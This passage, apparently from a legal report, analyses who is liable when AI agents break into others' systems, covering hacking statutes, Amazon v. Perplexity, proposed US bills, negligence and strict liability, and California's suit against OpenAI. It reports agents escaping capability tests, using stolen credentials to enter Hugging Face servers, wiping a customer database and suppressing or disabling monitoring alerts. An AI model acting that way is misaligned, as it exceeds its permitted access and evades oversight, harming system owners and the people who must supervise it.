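Federal authorities have shown little interest in testing these arguments. In an executive order, the White House told prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers, but by late September the FBI had announced no investigation of the developers. According to Tucker, FBI director Kash Patel suggested at a congressional hearing that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone in AI who broke criminal law.

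### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to an AI agent did so in a dispute over online shopping. Perplexity, an American AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose agent can shop on Amazon through the user's account. The user had given permission, but Amazon had refused it. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release to keep its AI products out of the store. Perplexity chose not to send a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent. Amazon sued in November 2025.

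On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), she found "strong evidence" of a violation and relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which a company kept accessing Facebook with users' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. Under her ruling, a website's refusal outweighed the user's permission. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, calls her decision a "shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents.

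The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, cancelled the order on 4 August. Comet's agent sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site but never communicate with Amazon's servers. The court therefore held that the user "accesses" Amazon, with Perplexity's help, and that Amazon's claim would probably fail. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* adds that the judges took "whoever … intentionally accesses" to mean a person rather than an AI tool. They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals. They limited the ruling to the evidence before them.

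The ruling could help OpenAI only in part. If the user is the one who accesses a system, OpenAI was the user in July, because no customer was involved. But Comet's users wanted to visit Amazon, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted to visit Hugging Face's servers. If only a person can "intentionally access" a computer, the agents' own purposes cannot supply the missing intent. The same reasoning is awkward for consumer products, because when an agent oversteps during a lawful task, as in the Australian gym case, it may place responsibility on the customer who typed the request rather than the company whose model found the flaw.

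Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Konnath, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then amended its lawsuit. At a hearing on 20 November the trial judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). Such a claim would largely avoid the dispute about agents, because an employee can intend to enter a website. On 1 December the judge trimmed the lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the iPhone and iPad version proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). Neither side has yet won on the merits.

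### The British statute

The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 leaves a similar gap in its basic offence. A person commits the offence, under section 1, by causing a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer, so the offence could cover a developer that told an agent to get into whatever it could find. It would not cover a developer that meant its agents to attack only test programs, because the access it intended was authorised. The maximum sentence is two years.

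Section 3 goes a little further than American law. It covers anyone who knowingly does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, and either intends to impair the computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. Causing an act counts as doing it. The prosecution need not prove that the defendant wanted to enter any computer. An engineer who knew that agents were running commands on a stranger's servers, and who launched more of them regardless of the risk of a breakdown, could face up to ten years in prison. The July record does not show that anyone at OpenAI knew this much while the attack was under way.

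Convicting the company would also be harder in England than in the United States. English courts traditionally attributed a crime to a company only through the few people who counted as its "directing mind and will", a group that would not include an on-call engineer. Parliament has widened that test to include senior managers, beginning with economic crimes in 2023.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

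At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026 about attacks by AI agents, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human defendants, could limit hacking laws, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm also proposed giving consumers a right to sue AI developers and deployers under the CFAA. The statute already lets some victims sue, so the proposal's practical value would depend on whether Congress also relaxed the intent requirement and the $5,000 threshold.

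The next day Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It has one test for operators (its term for those who run an agent) and another for developers, as MeriTalk describes them:

- An operator would be liable under provisions of the CFAA for knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would be criminally and civilly liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place when it knew, or had reason to know, of the agent's hacking capabilities.

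The federal Attorney General and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence under the CFAA. Hawley said the proposal would increase criminal penalties, and Murphy said it would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time".

Neither test requires an intention to enter. The operator only has to know that the agent is running. The second half of that test is odd because it requires the agent to be reckless, and recklessness is a human state of mind. Hawley's own description, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, is easier to apply. He speaks of users who deploy agents "in a reckless way", which would mean that the user must be reckless. A court would need to know which version Congress meant.

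The developer test is stricter still. "Had reason to know" is the language of negligence, so a developer could commit a crime, and possibly face prison, without realising that its agent could hack anything. In his newspaper article on the plan, Hawley mentioned only companies that *know* their agents are capable of crimes.

The proposed law would cover the July facts fairly well. OpenAI knew that its models could hack, since it was measuring that ability, so the case would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. A prosecutor would point to the shared package store, the June decision to continue and the lack of monitoring. OpenAI would point to its repairs and to the previously unknown flaw. The case would at least reach a jury, which could decide for either side. OpenAI had also knowingly run the agents, so the operator test would probably apply to it too, and Hugging Face's repair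 costs would count as loss. The law could not be used to punish the July conduct itself, because the Constitution forbids Congress to make past conduct criminal.

In the Meta incident, the bill would divide responsibility between Meta, as developer, and Irregular, which was running the agent. The Australian gym customer would be an operator who knowingly ran an agent. Based on MeriTalk's description, his liability would depend mostly on whether a lost place on a waiting list counts as hacking damage or loss.

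### Objections and replies

Many lawyers are uneasy about convicting people who meant no harm. Participants in the congressional panel that Keith covered warned against assigning criminal intent to a developer simply because its agent broke the law. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) argues that blame belongs to whoever commits the act, and compares the bill to charging a car maker when robbers use its car for their getaway. The comparison fits cases where someone orders an agent to attack, but not the July incident, in which the developer started the agent itself and nobody was using it to commit a crime.

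Hawley replies that responsibility for the damage you cause is a fundamental principle of American law. This is too broad as a description of criminal law, but there are precedents for punishing executives without proof of intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a food warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning. His fine was only $250, however, and a conviction without intent is much easier to accept when the penalty is that small.

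The bill might also deter research. RedState predicts a chilling effect on American companies in their race with China, and two of Hawley's Republican colleagues, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, stressed that competition at the hearing. It seems more serious that the bill could discourage developers from testing their models with the safeguards off, since the results would be evidence against them. The phrase "had reason to know" partly removes this incentive, because ignorance is a weak excuse for a frontier developer after July. Hawley wants the law to change behaviour, and he predicted that companies facing liability would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they develop and train their models.

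"Reasonable safeguards" is also a vague basis for a prison sentence. Engineers disagree about how to contain a capable agent, and a defendant is entitled to fair notice of what the criminal law forbids. Hawley's argument about products partly answers this objection. He told the hearing that every American corporation that makes a product already lives with liability for faulty ones, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). But those broad standards of care apply mostly in civil cases, where the penalty for a wrong guess is money. The developer test would be easier to defend if the bill kept "reason to know" for civil claims and required actual knowledge for crimes, or if Congress listed the safeguards it expects.

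The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that the senators introduced the bill on 1 October, though MeriTalk says only that they announced it. Congress had not passed it by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright reviewed it, and RedState thought it unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any unfinished bill lapses then and must be reintroduced.

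## Compensation for the victim: negligence, product liability and strict liability

The owner of a system that an AI agent has entered can sue without proving that anybody meant to break in. Outside the hacking statutes, a claim can rest on negligence, on a defective product or, occasionally, just on having caused the harm. The main difficulty is that an intrusion typically costs its victim money without injuring anyone or breaking any equipment, and American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss.

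### Duty, breach and causation

A negligence claim first requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, everyone is by default responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Courts there presume a duty when careless conduct injures a person or damages property, then consider whether policy reasons, such as an excessive burden on the defendant, justify an exception. A developer that runs agents able to hack would struggle to get an exception because it created the danger.

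Courts often decide whether a defendant breached its duty of care by weighing the cost of a precaution against the loss it would probably prevent. Judge Learned Hand used this test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Suppose that a safeguard costs $2 million and cuts the chance of an intrusion that would cause $100 million in losses from 5% to 1%. The expected loss falls from $5 million to $1 million. Because that $4 million reduction exceeds the safeguard's cost, a developer that leaves it out is negligent under this test.

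Nobody can state the real probabilities that precisely, and a jury would look more at what the company knew and how easily it could have taken the missing precaution. Pausing a test run in June would have delayed OpenAI somewhat. The Indian Express also repeats an allegation from the New York Times that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about security during model testing. Legal experts interviewed by the Indian Express thought a court could find a developer negligent in those circumstances. They also considered testing incidents fairly clear-cut, because no careless customer shares the blame.

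Hugging Face would then have to show that better care would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI could reply that its agents escaped through a flaw that even the manufacturer had not discovered, but OpenAI also says its newer monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, which weakens that reply. OpenAI could also try to reduce the damages by pointing to other people's mistakes, such as those of the 14 users whose credentials were in a public dataset. Most American states reduce compensation in proportion to the claimant's own fault, but it is hard to see why Hugging Face should be held responsible for what its users posted.

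California also bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The ban, enacted by AB 316 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted". An analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee lists the state's union federation among the bill's supporters and the California Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

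AB 316 does not create a new right to sue, and it expressly preserves arguments about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A developer can no longer argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can still make the nearly equivalent argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The ban on the first argument will therefore matter most when the developer had earlier warnings, because the second argument is then unavailable too.

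### When the only loss is money

In October 2015 a gas storage site near Los Angeles began leaking, and the leak lasted four months. About 15,000 people temporarily moved out of the neighbourhood. A taekwondo school, a day-care centre, a restaurant and other local businesses lost their customers and sued the gas company for the lost income. None claimed injury or property damage.

Justice Cuéllar (2019), writing for a unanimous state supreme court in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, held that the businesses could not recover in negligence because their losses were "purely economic", meaning they did not arise from injury to a person or physical damage to property. The gas company's duty to avoid injuring its neighbours and damaging their property did not extend to protecting their revenue.

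The court's main worry was where to limit liability. The businesses proposed a limit of five miles from the leak, but the judges saw no reason to compensate a shop 4.9 miles away and not one 5.1 miles away, or to compensate a shop but not its suppliers and laid-off staff. Unlimited claims might also deter useful activities and would be very hard for insurers to price, while each business can estimate and insure its own losses. The court admitted that its rule was sometimes unfair but called it the "least-worst rule out there". Courts in most other states follow the same rule.

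Californian courts make an exception if the defendant mishandled a transaction that was meant to benefit the claimant, as when a notary's careless preparation of a will deprived the intended heir of her inheritance. That does not help Hugging Face, because OpenAI's tests were not meant to benefit it. New Jersey goes further and protects any identifiable group that the defendant had particular reason to expect would suffer. Hugging Face would fit that test fairly well, because OpenAI's agents had already misused strangers' credentials on its site in May. But Cuéllar rejected the New Jersey approach as too unpredictable, and few other courts have adopted it.

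Hugging Face has two better arguments. It could argue that it suffered property damage, since the agents ran their own code on 41 of its machines and it had to rebuild systems. No hardware broke, however, and courts disagree about whether altered or deleted data counts as damaged property. It could also argue that the reasons for the rule do not apply to it. The agents broke into its own servers, so compensating it for investigation and repairs would not commit a court to compensating everyone who felt the effects. In a footnote, the California court expressly left open whether its concerns about drawing lines apply in cyberspace. It cited *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), in which Pennsylvania's highest court let employees of a hospital group sue it in negligence for financial losses after hackers stole their data. Those employees had given their employer the data, so their case was easier than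 a stranger's, but it shows that courts do not always apply the rule after a hack.

People harmed only indirectly have much weaker claims. When RubyGems closed registrations for four days, its maintainers bore the cost of cleaning up, and programmers who wanted to register may have missed deadlines. Those programmers are in the same position as the taekwondo school.

The economic-loss rule also reduces what a developer has reason to spend on precautions. The trial judge in the gas case, whom the higher courts overruled, warned that companies "will underinvest in precautions" unless they face the full cost of accidents. In the safeguard example, suppose that victims can recover only $10 million of the $100 million loss. The safeguard then cuts the developer's expected payments from $500,000 to $100,000, or to zero if installing it also clears the developer of negligence. Either saving is less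 than the safeguard's $2 million cost, so a developer that cares only about its legal bills will not install it, although leaving it out is still negligent. Such a developer has a financial reason to install the safeguard only if victims can recover at least $50 million, or $40 million if installing it also clears the developer of negligence.

The safeguard would also cost the developer more than it saved if fewer than 40% of victims ever learned whose agent had broken in, even if those who did could recover all their losses. The maintainers of RubyGems waited four months to find out whose agent was responsible.

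### Employee or instrument?

Under vicarious liability, the victim would not have to prove that the company was careless, because an employer is liable for its employees' wrongs at work even if it supervised them well. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* rules out vicarious liability for AI agents by treating a program as its user's instrument.

The instrument view is harsher on companies in one respect. An employer can escape liability if a delivery driver takes the van on a private trip, which lawyers call a frolic, but Dickinson Wright points out that a company cannot use that defence for a tool. However, the owner of a tool is generally liable only if the owner was at fault. So although the instrument view treats the agent's act as the company's, the victim must still prove that the company was careless.

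In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the negligence claim depended on the relationship between the parties. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it wrongly answered that passengers could claim the discount after travelling. A British Columbia tribunal found the airline negligent and awarded him C$650.88, plus interest and fees. Moffatt could recover a purely economic loss because Air Canada owed a duty to a customer who relied on information on its website, whereas an intrusion victim has not relied on anything the developer said.

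*Mobley v. Workday* used agency law in a different way. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens job applications, after employers using it repeatedly rejected him. Dickinson Wright reports that a federal court in California let him proceed on the theory that the vendor could be liable as the employers' agent. That theory treated Workday as the agent and its software as a tool. The ruling is preliminary and concerns discrimination statutes, which define employers to include their agents. It suggests that a vendor cannot always avoid liability by pointing to its customers once they have delegated a decision to it. In an intrusion, however, the customer has usually delegated a booking or a coding task, not the break-in.

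*AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) likens an AI system to an employee, so that the people behind it answer for it as employers do. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two Yale law professors, describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions and would judge their behaviour by objective standards, not by state of mind. If a human employee had copied Hugging Face's private code, that would have been a legal wrong, so under either approach OpenAI might have to pay even if its precautions had been excellent.

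These proposals have a drawback for victims, because treating the agent as an employee would bring back the frolic defence. OpenAI could argue that agents told to attack only test programs were acting outside their job when they attacked Hugging Face. It is also unclear who the employer would be when several companies supply one agent. PocketOS, for instance, gave work to the agent that wiped its database, but Anthropic and Cursor were better able to change the agent's behaviour.

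Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, object to the analogy between AI agents and employees. Employment law influences people through incentives and penalties, but AI agents are software and do not respond to the threat of dismissal. Desai and Riedl would instead use agency law to identify harms that designers should prevent, such as agents exceeding their authority or acting disloyally. One of their remedies is to use APIs, the interfaces through which programs make requests of each other. A shop's API, for example, can limit what any visiting program can order.

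This is sensible engineering advice for agents that use the interface as intended. It offers much less protection against agents that exploit flaws and use stolen credentials, as those in July did. Better design also does not compensate a victim when it fails. Desai and Riedl are probably right that companies should not manage software as if it were staff, but a legislature could still make companies pay for harm their agents cause, as employers do for harm their employees cause.

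### Is an unreleased model a product?

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defect in something it sold. The victim can sue without having bought the product. Courts long doubted whether software was a product, but Dickinson Wright cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida let product claims against a chatbot company go ahead. This liability is not always strict. When the alleged defect is in the design, many states require the victim to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to proving negligence.

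American product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products, and OpenAI never meant to distribute the July research model. If a car maker's prototype runs someone over during a test drive, the victim sues for negligent testing, and the same would presumably apply to a model that breaks out during a capability test. A minority of the July agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does give customers, but with its hacking filters switched off. OpenAI could therefore argue that any defect in that set-up was not in the customer version. Product liability is thus least useful for intrusions during internal use, which include the most serious ones of 2026.

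The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems across the United States. It counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm, which would get round the economic-loss rule. Its definition of design includes unexpected skills and behaviours, so a developer could not easily argue that it had not designed a surprising ability. A claimant would have four years to sue from the time it discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, which would help if an intrusion took months to trace. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, which Congress can do more easily with compensation than with criminal punishment.

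However, the bill would impose strict liability only if the system was defective "at the time of sale or distribution", and its design-defect test refers to the same moment. The bill defines developers to include companies that build AI for their own use, so the drafters may have wanted to cover internal models, but the liability provisions do not cover them.

Hugging Face might not be able to sue under the bill either, because the section that creates the right to sue gives it only to attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. In American statutes, an "individual" normally means a human being. However, the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", and its definition of a claimant includes companies. A one-line amendment could give companies the right to sue. According to *AI LEAD Act*, a page on the legislation-tracking site PolicySoup, the bill was still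 in committee in mid-2026.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault for defective products. It explicitly counts software as a product, including when customers use it over the internet, and treats AI developers as manufacturers. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the models involved in the 2026 intrusions.

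The directive also helps claimants with evidence. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose documents, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. Manufacturers keep some defences, such as showing that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. A developer could try that defence for behaviour nobody had seen before, but could hardly use it for an agent that escaped from a test after July 2026.

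Few victims of an intrusion could use these rules, because the European Union wrote them to protect people rather than businesses. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property they use solely for work or for data they use for work even some of the time. Nor can they claim for financial loss or a breach of privacy alone. Copying data does not count as destroying it, so the user whose 731-megabyte file the agents took in July would have no claim under the directive for the copying, though he might have one under data protection law. A company can still sue for negligence under national law, which the directive leaves in place.

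Claims over internal models are a little less hopeless under the directive than in America, because it covers products "put into service" as well as those put on the market. The phrase is meant for products such as lifts, which are first used before any sale. One could argue that a developer puts a model into service when it starts running the model for its own business. But the first use has to take place in the EU, so a research model running on American servers would probably not qualify.

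| Loss from an intrusion | Negligence in most US states | AI LEAD Act, if passed | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's cost of investigating and rebuilding | Courts disagree | Counts as harm, but the company may be unable to sue | No |
| Income that other businesses lose while a service is closed | Usually no | Counts as harm, with the same doubt about companies | No |
| Deletion of a person's private files | Courts disagree | Probably | Yes, unless the owner can restore them free of charge |
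| Copying of a person's private files | Courts disagree | If it causes financial loss or serious distress | No |

### Tigers, cattle and explosives

If a victim cannot recover through negligence or product liability, they could ask a court to extend an older form of strict liability, such as the rule for wild animals. A tiger's keeper is strictly liable because tigers are dangerous by nature and few people need to keep one. AI agents fit this description poorly, because millions of people use AI models for harmless work, and an agent's tendency to break into computer systems varies with its training, task and safeguards.

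Dogs are a closer match for AI agents. Under the traditional rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable only after learning that that particular dog is dangerous. Because an OpenAI team had seen some of the agents' misbehaviour in May 2026, a court that followed the analogy could hold OpenAI strictly liable for what similar agents did in July, but not for the first escape. Nor would a member of the public be strictly liable for a booking assistant that had never misbehaved before.

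Straying livestock are an even closer analogy. In many places, an owner whose livestock stray onto a neighbour's land must pay for the damage without proof of carelessness, because the owner, not the neighbour, is responsible for keeping them in. As with an intrusion, the harm lies in the trespass itself. Developers are also responsible for containment, since they build the sandbox and choose its connections to the outside.

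The test for abnormally dangerous activities is more explicit. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and poses a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. Tests of hacking ability with the filters off are uncommon, because only a few companies run them on frontier models, whereas businesses now widely use ordinary agents.

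It is less clear whether reasonable care would make such tests safe. OpenAI's staff let a run continue after a warning, and Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. These look like ordinary mistakes, which suggests that careful testing might be acceptably safe and that negligence law could deal with careless testing. But a developer that claims it did everything right weakens this argument, because if agents escape despite every reasonable precaution, the activity starts to look abnormally dangerous. The case for treating it that way may grow stronger as agents get better at finding previously unknown flaws.

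The classification would also affect Meta, which could no longer avoid liability simply by blaming Irregular's settings. A company is not usually liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but it cannot pass on responsibility for abnormally dangerous work.

A weakness of all these analogies is that the modern American rules on animals and dangerous activities cover only physical harm, meaning injury to people or damage to property. Unless a court accepts that the agents damaged Hugging Face's property, a strict liability claim of this kind fails for the same reason as a negligence claim.

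### Should a careful developer have to pay?

Many people who agree on little else want AI companies to be liable for their systems. They include Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and Lina Khan, who ran the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, according to the Indian Express. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress in September that liability was the "best way to guarantee safety". Such statements do not settle whether a developer should pay when it has taken reasonable care.

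The best argument for strict liability is that victims may lack the information they need to prove negligence. They have to work out which precautions were missing and what those would have cost, using logs that the developer holds and that agents may have tampered with. Courts also have no settled standard for containing a capable agent. Under strict liability, the victim would need to prove only whose agent it was and what the intrusion cost.

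Strict liability also affects decisions that negligence law barely influences. Once the developer in the example installs its $2 million safeguard, it has taken reasonable care, so under negligence law strangers bear the remaining 1% chance of a $100 million loss. A strictly liable developer would bear that $1 million expected loss itself, which would give it a reason to look for protections that no court yet expects, or to run fewer dangerous tests. Fairness is another argument for strict liability, because the developer profits from its research, while the owner of a system that its agents break into gets nothing and never agreed to the risk.

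However, testing a model with the filters off benefits everyone, because it reveals what the model can do before its release. A developer that bears all the costs of testing but gains only part of the benefit may test too little, which would make the public less safe. Strict liability could also punish the wrong people if it covered everyone who runs an agent, since a person who asks an assistant to book a table cannot inspect the model. The worry about endless claims in the gas case also becomes more serious, because a developer could no longer limit its liability by being careful.

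These objections apply more to a broad rule than to a narrow one. California already has a narrow rule for oil spills. Cuéllar notes that people who earn at least a quarter of their income from activities that use natural resources can recover lost profits after a spill without proving fault. A legislature could similarly require developers to pay, regardless of fault, when their agents break into someone's system during internal use. It could limit the claim to the owner's costs of investigation and repair. Such a rule would not apply to ordinary users, and it would keep developers' liability within limits they could plan for.

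However, it would not do enough to prevent intrusions. If repairs account for $10 million of a $100 million loss, the developer in the example still saves only $400,000 by spending $2 million on the safeguard. The system's owner would recover its repair costs, but the developer would need another reason to install the safeguard.

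## Lawsuits brought in the public's name

A court order could give the developer another reason to adopt a safeguard, because a judge can require one even if it costs more than any victim could recover. By mid-November 2026 several states and campaign groups had asked courts for orders against OpenAI or its competitors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened an inquiry.

### Why others sue when the victims do not

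The head of Hugging Face has said he has no plans to sue. Other victims may not know whose agent broke in, or may have lost too little to justify paying a lawyer.

A state attorney general can sue without having suffered a loss, and can subpoena documents before deciding whether to sue. The attorney general can also ask a court for an order covering future tests, whereas damages pay for past harm. Campaign groups have no subpoena power, and courts usually require them to show a loss of their own.

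Most of the suits rely on unfair-competition law, which covers unlawful or misleading business conduct, or on public nuisance law, which covers unreasonable interference with a right the public shares.

| Who is acting | Against whom | Main legal basis | What they want | Status in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | OpenAI | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Safe testing, penalties, surrender of profits | Filed 16 November, no ruling |
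| Florida | OpenAI and its head, Sam Altman | Deceptive practices, public nuisance and others | No new models without outside approval | Sued 1 June; request of 28 September pending |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | OpenAI | Unfair competition, computer-access statute | A finding of liability for the July attack | Filed 29 September, no ruling |
| Four other nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition | A freeze on more capable models | Filed 12 November, no ruling |
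| FTC | AI developers | Unfair or deceptive practices | Information, so far | Inquiry public since 30 September |

### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September as part of a formal investigation already under way, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November, in the first lawsuit by a state over the attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. California has a lot to lose from a conflict with the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* puts AI-related venture capital in the state at $366 billion in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and credits that money with helping to turn a budget deficit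 into a surplus.

The state calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from its models during experiments while assuring the public of strict control and constant oversight. It also relies on events after July. In early October, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The state needs this evidence because a judge has little reason to issue an order about future tests if OpenAI has already fixed the problem.

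To prove public nuisance, California must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with health or the use of property, affecting a whole community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's argument that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Few people would defend testing described as unsafe, so OpenAI would presumably compare the harm with the value of testing in general.

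The other claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. "Fraudulent" here means likely to deceive the public, so the state does not have to prove that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI promised robust monitoring and test environments strong enough to stop a model from causing real damage. OpenAI's admission that it had focused its monitoring elsewhere helps the state. But the result will depend on OpenAI's exact words, because a general statement that it monitors its models is much easier to defend than a promise of constant oversight.

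If California wins only on the safety promises, it might achieve little, because OpenAI could obey an order against misleading statements by promising less and leaving its tests unchanged. To change the tests, California has to win on nuisance or show that the testing itself was unlawful or unfair.

### What the penalties could amount to

California wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a judge counted 80 of the losses of control that OpenAI has admitted as one violation each by both defendants, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. It could be lower, because $2,500 is the maximum per violation and some of the losses of control may not have broken a law.

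Counting each of the roughly 700 agents in the July attack as a separate violation would raise the maximum to $3.5 million. Counting a violation for each person who received a false promise could raise it much further, to $5 billion if a million Californians received one.

California's courts have accepted large counts of violations before. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about pelvic mesh implants, an appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. The trial judge had counted misleading communications such as brochures and the instructions packed with the implants. A judge must also consider how serious the conduct was and how wealthy the defendant is, so nobody can predict the size of any penalty against OpenAI with much confidence.

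The state also wants OpenAI to surrender profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI never sold the research model behind most of the July attack, so the state would have to connect its other earnings to unsafe testing or misleading promises. Unless the court counts those profits generously, an order about how OpenAI tests its models would affect the company far more than surrendering them.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out his company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI has published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. Other developers' agents have also broken into outside systems, but this does little for OpenAI's defence, just as a factory that pollutes a river gains little by showing that its neighbours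 do too. Pusateri's point is more persuasive as an argument for industry-wide rules.

The number of incidents came from OpenAI, and a company has a reason to admit less if it expects a state to seek a penalty for each incident it admits. Bonta already accuses OpenAI of holding back details, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). But a lawsuit gives the state another way to get them, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over evidence and punish it for refusing.

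### Lead paint and opioids

An earlier case, *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), shows how far judges will stretch public nuisance. Ten Californian cities and counties won against three companies over lead paint in old houses. The companies or their predecessors had promoted the paint for use inside homes although they knew it could poison children. The trial judge ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund to remove the hazard. An appeals court upheld the finding of nuisance but limited the order to houses built before 1951, which reduced the amount to about $409 million. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

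The Oklahoma Supreme Court took a much narrower view in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), when it threw out a $465 million judgment over the marketing of opioid painkillers. The judges reasoned that selling a lawful product rarely interferes with a public right, and that Johnson & Johnson had no control over its pills after selling them. They also objected that the trial judge had taken over the legislature's job by creating and funding public programmes.

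California's case against OpenAI is stronger on control than either of those cases. OpenAI was running the agents on its own computers when they attacked, which makes it more like a factory emitting smoke than a manufacturer whose product is in somebody's home. Causation is also more direct, because nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In 2021, by contrast, a judge in Orange County, California, rejected nuisance claims against several opioid makers because the local governments had not proved that misleading marketing led to improper prescriptions.

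Proving what OpenAI knew will be harder. In *ConAgra*, the companies were liable because they promoted the paint despite knowing about the hazard. Bonta can point to the escapes in May and June, while OpenAI can reply that its leaders did not understand what those escapes meant.

The public right is the weakest part of the state's theory. The *ConAgra* judges treated safe housing as an interest of the whole community, but a break-in at Hugging Face looks like a wrong against one company and some of its users. The closure of RubyGems to new users is a better example of harm to a public right, because many programmers depend on RubyGems. Reuters reports that the state accuses OpenAI of impeding Californians' use of property by disrupting local organisations and services. How many Californians lost the use of anything, and for how long, may therefore matter a lot.

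Lead paint also stays on a wall until somebody removes it, whereas the July agents stopped within days, so California has to argue that the nuisance is OpenAI's continuing practice of running dangerous tests. If that argument succeeds, a judge might order OpenAI to pay for protection as well as change its tests. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments, which resembles the reasoning behind the lead-paint fund.

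### Suing under California's computer-access law
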